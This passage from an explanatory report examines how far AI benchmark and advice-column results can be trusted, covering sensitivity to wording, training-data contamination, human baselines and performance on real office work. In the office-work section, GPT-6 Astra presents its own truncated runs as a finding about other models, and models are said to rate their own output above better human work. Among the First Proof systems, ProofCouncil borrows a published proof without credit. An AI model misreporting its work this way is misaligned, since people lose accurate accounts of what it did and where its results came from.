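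Tests that describe the same outcomes as gains or losses also give mixed results. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose how to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps of 28 to 66 points for two models in similar choices, even when they could read extra information, and smaller gaps for the other four. All six answer without reasoning first, and the paper cites a study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely unaffected. However, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that this kind of framing affected high-stakes advice from all seven models tested.

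### What this means for the favorable ratings

Readers who preferred a model's advice to an ethicist's usually saw one reply to one version of a letter, so they couldn't tell whether a different wording would have produced the opposite advice. GPT-4o, one of the models they preferred, was also one of the four in Cheung and colleagues' study. The ratings are still evidence that people found those replies useful, but not that the model would give the same advice to another person with the same problem.

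Sensitivity to wording probably undermines the ratings less than one would expect from the most dramatic figures. Many of those figures come from small models or from questions that allow only a one-word answer, while a letter to a columnist is long and gets a reasoned reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results are more relevant because the posts they used resemble such letters. In their study, changing the point of view altered about a quarter of the verdicts.

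The ethicist might not be perfectly consistent either. Philosophers' judgments depend on the order in which they read dilemmas, and nobody in the advice-column studies sent Appiah two versions of the same letter. Cheung and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between people and models on moral dilemmas, but their participants were ordinary Americans and their models date from 2024. It is therefore unclear whether today's best models are more or less consistent than an ethicist.

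Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told Dolan that their study did not test whether biased advice sways people. Pfeffer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can influence users' moral judgments without their realizing it.

Someone who wants advice can at least ask the question both ways and see whether the answer changes. Lee and colleagues also found that omission bias fell on average when a model had to state a general moral principle before answering. Asking the model for a tentative answer and then for the best case against it made the bias worse.

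## Had the models already seen the answers?

Rewording a question can also help show whether a model is working out the answer or remembering it. Companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, including many published tests and their answer keys. A model that remembers the answers can score well without being good at the subject.

Having seen the answers in training probably inflates models' scores on older public tests, and some of the minor open problems that AI seemed to solve already had published solutions. But this explains little of the best models' recent success in mathematics. In the advice-column studies, leaked replies are less of a worry than the chance that models learned from the columnist's many other published columns.

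### What counts as contamination?

Suppose a test includes the question "If 12 people all shake hands with one another, how many handshakes are there?" The answer is 66, and a model could have come across it in several ways.

| What the model has seen | Example | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | The handshake question, with the answer 66 | Perhaps only memory |
| A paraphrase | The same question about "a dozen guests", with the answer 66 | Perhaps only memory |
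| A related solved problem | The puzzle for 10 people, with an explanation of why the answer is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 | The model can adapt a known method |
| The answer, through a web search during the test | A website of puzzle solutions | The model can search |

If a model has already seen a question or a paraphrase of it, its score is inflated, because it may be unable to solve a new one. Learning from related problems is usually legitimate, since people also learn from worked examples. But *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that has seen three similar problems may still have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

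Whether web search is legitimate depends on what the test is for. Looking up the handshake answer is fine for someone planning a party, but it ruins a test of reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web on FrontierMath because its problems are not public and its rules allow looking up papers. A search can still make a problem easier than its author intended. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

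### Detecting a remembered answer

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can search the web for the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search found large parts of the question online along with the correct answer. This shows that a model could have seen those questions, but not that it remembers them.

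If a model can continue a question after being shown only part of it, that is stronger evidence that it has seen the question before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, was given the first 60% of each problem in a popular mathematics benchmark and accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of the problems. Reddy M and Karmakar also tested whether models could fill in a single missing word, but success at this is much weaker evidence because a good reader can often guess the word.

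Testers can also change a question's numbers or its wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic of both changes. If the handshake puzzle has 13 people instead of 12, a model that reasons should answer 78, while one that relies on memory may still answer 66. If only the wording changes, a model that reasons should still answer 66, while one that relies on memory may get it wrong.

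Reddy M and Karmakar tried the second kind of change on about 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question in entirely different words, keeping the same correct answer, and six models answered both versions.

| Model | Original questions (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | −13.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | −10.4 |
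| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | +8.9 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | −5.1 |

Qwen3's percentages are consistent with 80 correct answers out of 96 on the original questions and 67 on the reworded ones. If rewording left the questions equally hard, about 13 of the 80 depended on familiar wording. The model still did far better on the reworded questions than the 25% it would get by guessing, so memory of the wording explains only a small part of its score.

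The study is small, and GPT-4o may have garbled some questions, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. GPT-4o may also do better on its own phrasing. The paper's two averages for the original questions should be nearly equal, but they are 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject. In another version, which described people and things without naming them, scores on moral questions fell by 19.8 points. But wording also changes models' moral judgments on dilemmas they have never seen, so this drop is poor evidence of contamination.

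### New questions and private ones

The simplest protection is to use questions newer than the model's training data. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes testing GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a way of finding a function's minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper concerns how large the steps can be if no step may lower the function more than the one before. Its first version proved that steps of up to 1/L meet this condition, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/L.

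Bubeck gave the model only the first version of the paper, and the model proved a limit of 1.5/L. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web. If the model had copied the second version, it would presumably have given that version's better limit.

This protection weakens as people publish solutions and companies train new models on them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems, proposes removing any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

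Private questions stay useful for longer, but a tester can leak them by running a model whose provider keeps the data. First Proof's rules guard against this, so Abouzaid and colleagues could not try June's problems in advance on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was available only in versions that kept data.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are private, but OpenAI has seen most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

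*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a reply in which Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he says in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

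By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. A model that relied on remembered solutions should do better on these than on the rest. Epoch AI has published the comparison for two models:

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
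| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what contamination would produce. The held-out problems may be easier, though, which could hide some memorization. Running other companies' models on both sets would help rule this out. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if memorization explained the whole difference, the model's score would have been 42% instead of 50%.

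Access also can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the current Tier 4. Epoch AI removed only seven problems from that tier in June 2026, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain, unless the split has changed. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the tier, so it must have solved at least 12 of the held-out ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% even though Anthropic has no such access.

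### Erdős problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

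The misunderstanding was partly about the word "open". On Bloom's site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and found none (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own." This seems unfair, because the mistake was to present a successful literature search as a set of new proofs. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 identified the papers and that some were hard to find. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a side comment in a 1961 paper and depended on earlier work in German. The paper that settles Problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.

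When a model gives a proof without a source, it is harder to tell whether it had already seen the answer. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted about Problem 333, which he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Problem 397, which two AI systems solved separately, was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

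Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open. At one point they thought it had found new solutions to nine, but the number fell to four as they and others found earlier work. On four of the problems that had already been solved, the model's reasoning showed no sign of copying, but the model could have absorbed the published solution during training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism." Writing a proof in Lean doesn't show that it is new, because Lean checks only whether the proof is correct.

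One case looks much more like copying. Bubeck and colleagues report that two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question about codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. Asking a model separately for earlier work is therefore an easy precaution, though the model may miss some.

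The volunteers' wiki of AI work on Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Besides the 57 problems with no known comparable literature, *From Solvers to Research* counts 24 where people found such literature only afterward. So about 30% of the results that once looked new had a precedent, and the true share may be higher. For Problem 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding old solutions found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says one might still exist.

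### Borrowing a method: First Proof's Problem 2

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at its ends. Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof in 2025 that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to form one. To keep the AI systems from simply citing this theorem, he posed a version for First Proof's June round in which the surface consists of triangles that can stretch. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve this version fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

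All three systems that solved the problem followed Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of the paper line by line without citing it, reusing the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H. UCLA's harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject, but not Schwartz's. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz's paper, but only as background for a different part of the proof.

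Nobody had published a solution to this exact problem, so the systems had no answer to copy. Mathematicians may also adapt a published argument if they give credit. Abouzaid and colleagues say that ProofCouncil's lack of attribution would probably have led a journal to reject the work immediately. The borrowing also limits what the three passes show. They are good evidence that AI systems can carry a known proof over to a new setting, but not that they could have found the original argument. (ProofCouncil's second half did include a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.)

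### Advice columns in the training data

Meincke and colleagues chose dilemmas newer than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so Appiah's replies could not have been in the released model's training data. They note that in Danica Dillion's study of GPT-4o, however, the model's training data overlap at least partly with the columns used. GPT-4o may therefore have been trained on some of Appiah's replies.

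Having already seen Appiah's answers probably doesn't explain why readers preferred GPT-4o. A model that only repeated his advice would tend to tie with him. To win, it would have to improve on what it remembered, for example by keeping the reasoning and making the prose warmer. GPT-4 also did about as well as Appiah on dilemmas it had never seen, although differences between the two studies make this a rough comparison.

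Choosing new dilemmas still leaves Appiah's views in the training data. Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 had been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns and had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah." Letters to an advice column also resemble one another. If Appiah has often discussed when to reveal a friend's secret, a model can apply the same reasoning to a new letter about a cheating husband, much as the systems in First Proof adapted Schwartz's proof.

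Whether a model trained on published advice hardly matters to someone who wants advice, since human advisers also learn from other people's work. It matters more for the claim that a model matches an ethicist, because part of the model's success may come from training on that ethicist's writing. A fairer test would use an ethicist who has published little, or dilemmas unlike any that columnists have discussed.

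Contamination could also affect MoReBench, which has made 500 of its dilemmas public. Newer models may have trained on the philosophers' rubrics, which would help them list the same considerations. But Mistral 7B, which is older than the benchmark, wrote rubrics that covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as GPT-5.4's did, so leaked rubrics can't be the main reason for the high coverage.

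### Which results could contamination explain?

Contamination most seriously weakens claims that a model narrowly beats people on an old public test, because losing 5 to 14 points, as in the MMLU example, could put the model's score below theirs. Contamination is a much weaker explanation for high scores on new olympiad problems or First Proof's unpublished ones, although models can still benefit from having seen similar problems.

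An AI proof of an obscure open problem deserves some suspicion until people have searched the literature carefully. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians had already found every AI solution to an Erdős problem known at the time, but never published some of them because they seemed unimportant. This is hard to believe of a famous problem, since a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is also very unlikely to be a copy, because it contradicted what mathematicians expected.

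FrontierMath Erdős gives a more systematic measure, because none of its 68 problems had a known solution when Epoch AI chose them. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the benchmark run, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts, which had larger budgets and don't count toward its score.

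## Were the human experts given a fair comparison?

A test with no leaked answers gives a trustworthy score for the model, but a claim that the model beat people also requires a trustworthy score for the people. Testers usually put much less work into the human score. Some choices in these studies, such as short time limits, favor the model, and others favor the people. In mathematics, recent models' lead on FrontierMath is too large for such choices to explain, at least against people working under a tight time limit. In ethics, the best-known comparisons use a single columnist as the human expert.

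### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI brought about 40 people to MIT to attempt 23 FrontierMath questions. Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. They worked in eight teams of four or five for four and a half hours. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The top three teams won up to $1,000, and everyone else received $150.

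The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the questions, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five questions, or 22%. Each question was worth more than four percentage points, so the model beat the average team by less than one question.

Epoch AI chose questions to suit the human participants. Seven needed only the background of a strong undergraduate, and 16 were in fields that the participating experts knew. Epoch AI did this because the full benchmark covers more fields than anyone can master, and it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge.

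The time limit favored the model. In four and a half hours, a team of four or five people had at most 22.5 person-hours, or less than an hour per question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives several hours per question as typical for a specialist. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes. The teams also scored two points for an advanced question and one for a general one, so a team might sensibly have skipped an easy question to work on a hard one.

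Epoch AI thought the 19% average slightly understated human ability, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it gives 35%, which is too generous because people then get eight attempts at each question and the model gets one. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance on these questions at around 20% to 30%.

### Why eight teams did not solve 83%

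Counting a question as solved if any of the eight teams solved it is like reporting pass@8 for a model. If each team had an independent 20% chance of solving each question, the chance that at least one team solved a given question would be 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%. Together the teams would have solved about 19 of the 23 questions, but they solved eight.

The main reason is that the questions were not equally hard. An average of 19% means the eight teams gave about 35 correct answers in total. These were all on the same eight questions, so four or five teams solved each of those on average, and nobody solved the other 15. If every team had a 55% chance on each of eight questions and no chance on the rest, a team would solve 4.4 questions on average (19%) and the teams together would almost certainly solve all eight (35%), which matches the contest's results.

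The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.7 on the Leipzig questions. Its success rate was 15% per attempt, and it solved 44% of the questions when given 20 attempts. If the questions had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96%. More attempts help most with questions that a person or model can sometimes solve, and not at all with questions they can never solve.

A fair comparison gives the model and the humans the same number of attempts, whether one each or eight each. With one attempt each, o4-mini and the average team did about equally well. Nobody compared them with eight attempts each, but every question o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team.

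### Adjusting for the mix of questions

The contest also had a larger share of hard questions than FrontierMath as a whole. To estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, Epoch AI weighted the success rate in each tier by that tier's share of the benchmark. The table shows the calculation for the eight teams combined. The numbers solved in each tier are inferred from the published percentages.

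| Tier | Questions in the contest | Solved by at least one team | Success rate | Share of the contest | Share of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 4 | 100% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13% | 40% |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 70% | 40% |

Weighted by the full benchmark's shares, the combined score is 0.20 × 100% + 0.40 × 67% + 0.40 × 12.5% = 52%, up from 35%. The same adjustment raises the average team's score from 19% to 30%.

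Adjusting for difficulty is right in principle, but here three Tier 2 questions count for 40% of the result. If the teams had solved one of them instead of two, the combined estimate would have been 38%.

Epoch AI also doubted the adjustment because the same method overestimated o4-mini's score on the full benchmark. It gives about 37%, but the model actually scored 19%. The contest's Tier 1 and 2 questions may have been easy for their tiers. If that inflated the human estimates by the same proportion, the true figures would be about 15% for an average team and 27% for all eight teams combined.

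Epoch AI suggested 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark. That range is probably too high for people working under the contest's time limit and too low for specialists with several days per problem.

Faulty questions may have lowered everyone's scores. The contest took place before the audit that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If the contest's questions were typical, about ten of the 23 had an error, and some correct solutions may have received no credit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the repairs, but their ranking stayed similar.

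By then, Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. No reasonable correction to the human score would bring a team with four and a half hours close to that. But the contest can't show how specialists would compare if they had a week.

### What selection does to First Proof

First Proof compares the AI systems only with the contributors' own proofs, which the contributors wrote at their own pace. Several of the organizers' choices affect how well the systems appear to do in this comparison.

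| Choice | Whom it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors submit only problems they have solved | People | Their failures never enter the test, so the human score is always 100% |
| Contributors try the problems on current models first | People | Some problems that models can already solve drop out |
| Referees check the human proofs in advance | People | Contributors can revise their proofs, while AI systems get one try |
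| The human proof must be short | Models, probably | Results that need a long argument, with more places to go wrong, drop out |
| A model must be able to understand the question | Models | Contributors can reword a confusing problem |
| The systems have 24 hours | Models | Most contributors needed days, weeks or months |

The time limit would put human mathematicians at a serious disadvantage. In the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues published the contributors' estimates of how long their problems had taken. Problem 7's contributors found the answer after three or four hours. Problem 1 took several days, although a referee thought that someone who knew the right papers could solve it in a few hours. Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4. For a mathematician who had 24 hours for all ten problems, in ten different fields, solving even one would be a good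 result. GPT-5.5 Pro took a total of 5.8 hours on the nine problems for which the organizers logged its time.

The effect of screening is probably smaller. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes the screening from a contributor's point of view. The group prepared about 20 problems and checked whether each was "broken", meaning a current model could solve it or come close. One contributor found that models could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably.

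Only two candidate problems dropped out at this stage in June. If both had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved them, its result would have risen only from six or seven out of 10 (published counts differ) to eight or nine out of 12. But contributors may also have held back problems they expected a model to solve easily, and nobody has counted those.

The rule that a person must already have solved each problem affects the comparison most. Suppose a mathematician solves one in five of the problems she works on. If she submits only the solved ones to First Proof, the human score is 100%. If the unsolved ones go onto a list of open problems for AI, the human score on that list is 0%. Neither score measures her ability, so First Proof can't show that people are better than models, and a list of open problems that AI has solved can't by itself show that models are better than people.

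### A random sample of conjectures

One way to reduce selection is to draw problems at random. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and had a model remove those that were not open. They then sampled 200, one per paper, so that a paper with dozens of conjectures would not dominate. Three OpenAI models attempted the conjectures in turn, each taking only those still unresolved.

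The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which would settle 125 of the 200 if correct. When a new copy of the same model reviewed each answer, 84% passed. No experts checked the answers, and model reviewers often accept bad proofs, so the true success rate could be well below the roughly 52% these figures imply.

Some of the counterexamples also rely on careless wording in the conjectures. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs by giving a graph with a single point, which it labeled a "literal counterexample". The conjecture's author would probably just add the missing condition. For the first two rounds, Jenne and colleagues had a model sort the counterexamples that passed review, and it classed about 60% as standard examples a specialist would think to try.

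Testing models on a random sample of conjectures shows how they do on ordinary ones better than a list of famous successes does. But it doesn't provide a human baseline, because the mathematicians who published these conjectures had by definition not settled them, and some may have spent only an afternoon trying. A fairer comparison would give specialists the same conjectures and a fixed amount of time.

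### One columnist for a whole profession

In the studies comparing GPT-4 and GPT-4o with The Ethicist, Kwame Anthony Appiah is the only ethicist giving advice. Using 50 of his columns instead of 20 gives a more precise score for him, but it doesn't show how other ethicists would do. On FrontierMath, o4-mini scored nine percentage points above the weakest human team and four below the strongest, so if only one team had taken part, the result would have depended on which team it was.

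Appiah's advice is probably harder to beat than most ethicists' would be, because newspapers look for columnists who write well. A columnist or editor also chooses which letters to answer and can skip those that wouldn't make a good column, much as First Proof's contributors leave out problems they couldn't solve. Both kinds of selection favor the human experts.

The column format also works against an expert. A columnist has to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem, so some of the space may go to general points that are of little use to the person who wrote in. An ethicist advising a patient's family in a hospital doesn't have to interest a wider audience.

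A columnist also usually answers a letter without asking the writer any questions, even though the answers could change the advice. If a woman asks whether to report her brother's tax fraud, a good adviser might first want to know whether she has talked to him, whether she signed any of the forms and how sure she is of the facts.

The models in these studies couldn't ask questions either, so the conditions were equal in that respect. But experienced advisers may be especially good at asking questions, and the studies didn't test that skill. It's unclear whether a live test would help the ethicist, since a chatbot can ask questions too. The live study of charity donations doesn't settle the matter, because its human advisers were other paid participants.

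### A stricter test: TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compare models with experts at designing AI experiments. Their human comparison is much more careful, though the subject is neither mathematics nor ethics. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and whose experience matched one of eight tasks. An example of such a task, which the study did not use, is choosing which web pages to train a small language model on.

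Each expert was first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. Experts and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. Both described their experiments to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote all the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. It was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

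Jaffe and Sherburn use a multiplier to compare how efficiently models and experts used their computing time. A model that needs 20 hours to match the score an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no more efficient than the experts.

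These results are more impressive because the comparison uses the best human attempt at each task but the average of six attempts by a model. This resembles counting a FrontierMath question as solved if any team solved it. With three experts of equal ability, the best of three attempts would typically beat the average by a little under one standard deviation. Opus 5.5 still did better, and it cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

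Jaffe and Sherburn used only eight tasks, so the result depends heavily on which ones they chose, and they trust the trend across models more than any single multiplier. The 2.3 multiplier is also partly indirect, because it combines Opus 5.5's advantage over an older model, Opus 5, with Opus 5's result against the experts.

Working through an AI coder may have held the experts back. Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it used the separate coder or wrote its own code, but researchers who are used to writing and inspecting their own code might be hindered more.

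The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had seen the scoring method. Experts also seemed better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest ones measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

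TasteVal can show that a model beats experts because its score comes from the outcome of an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while they agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Tests of ethical advice that use experts' verdicts as the answer key have the same problem.

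### What a good human baseline requires

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and reporting the percentage of people the model outperforms. They propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school because they want to compare AI with people in general. A claim about experts would instead need a similarly broad sample of the profession.

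Burnell and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty in a sample's highest score is hard to estimate. This is a drawback of using the best expert as the baseline, as TasteVal does, because recruiting one more person could raise the highest score considerably. Reporting the experts' average score as well would help.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for details of the conditions in which people took the test, including the resources they had. Testers should explain their choice if they summarize the human scores with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the model. If there is no human baseline, they should say why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as experts' judgments. The First Proof contributors' estimates of how long their problems took are a useful but rough substitute for a baseline.

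Epoch AI's competition meets most of these standards, so readers can see where its human estimate might be wrong. Many published baselines are harder to assess because reports hardly ever state a time limit, as *HumanVQA* found for image benchmarks.

A good baseline for ethical advice would need a range of ethicists, each answering the same dilemmas as the model, with time to think and a chance to ask questions. Using the best expert answer, as TasteVal does, would be harder because there is no agreed score for choosing it. Cost is less of an obstacle. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts' salaries, having 20 ethicists each spend an hour on each of 20 dilemmas would cost $47,600.

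## Do high scores carry over to real work and real decisions?

Even a fair comparison with experts measures only performance on a test. Before people rely on a model at work or in a private decision, they need evidence that it does as well on problems nobody has tidied up, for people who may use it badly and will live with the results. In a newspaper study, a woman whose brother is cheating on his taxes has already picked out the relevant facts, and the people who rate the replies have nothing at stake. If she types her story into a chatbot, she may forget to say that she signed one of the forms, or act only on the part of the reply she likes.

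There is much less evidence about whether high scores carry over to real work and decisions than about the scores themselves, and it is discouraging for the models tested so far. Models with top benchmark scores still produce office work that an employer would send back. In a large medical experiment, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. There is very little evidence about what people do after receiving ethical advice from a model.

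### Office work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own employees' work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

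*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work by the share of rubric items it meets, using the items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a second report published in November, gives hand-graded results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average score 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

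| Model | Report | Capabilities index | Score on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 174 | 65% |

If the tasks in the two reports were comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index and none on the work tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on the work tasks. A buyer who chose between the two November models by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in how well they did the work. But the test has only 11 equally weighted tasks, so complete failure on two can lower the average by 18 points.

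A different set of tasks can also reverse the order of the models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but call it bad at software engineering. They picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Neither ranking is wrong, but a company should be wary of applying either one to work that its test didn't include.

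### Why 65% is still a failed task

A quick reader would miss many of the models' mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Suppose a model would have answered 70% of the questions correctly with enough room. If that rate also applied to the lost runs, its measured score would be 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%, which understates its ability by 15 points.

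Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is especially awkward because a company trying to save on human checking might have the model review its own drafts.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every October submission if a person had handed it in. A report can have correct data, working code and tidy formatting and still be useless because its main conclusion is false. The rubric items a model meets may also be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean automation is 65% complete.

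Scores can therefore rise with little effect on the amount of human work until a model is good enough at a task to take it over. This has already happened with one task, basic chart-making. Epoch AI dropped it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and the step is now partly automated. In November, two Claude models also matched a contractor, but not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

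The employee standard is demanding because employees can usually ask a colleague what a request means and revise a draft after comments, and the models could do neither. A model that falls short of the standard for finished work might still do as well as a new hire working alone on a first attempt.

AI models do better on OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This may be because the benchmark leaves out the hardest parts of people's jobs, or because companies are slow to adopt a capable tool. Economic statistics alone can't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI's own tests support the first, since slow adoption can't explain a cluttered chart or a misread experiment.

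### Medical advice: good alone, worse with people

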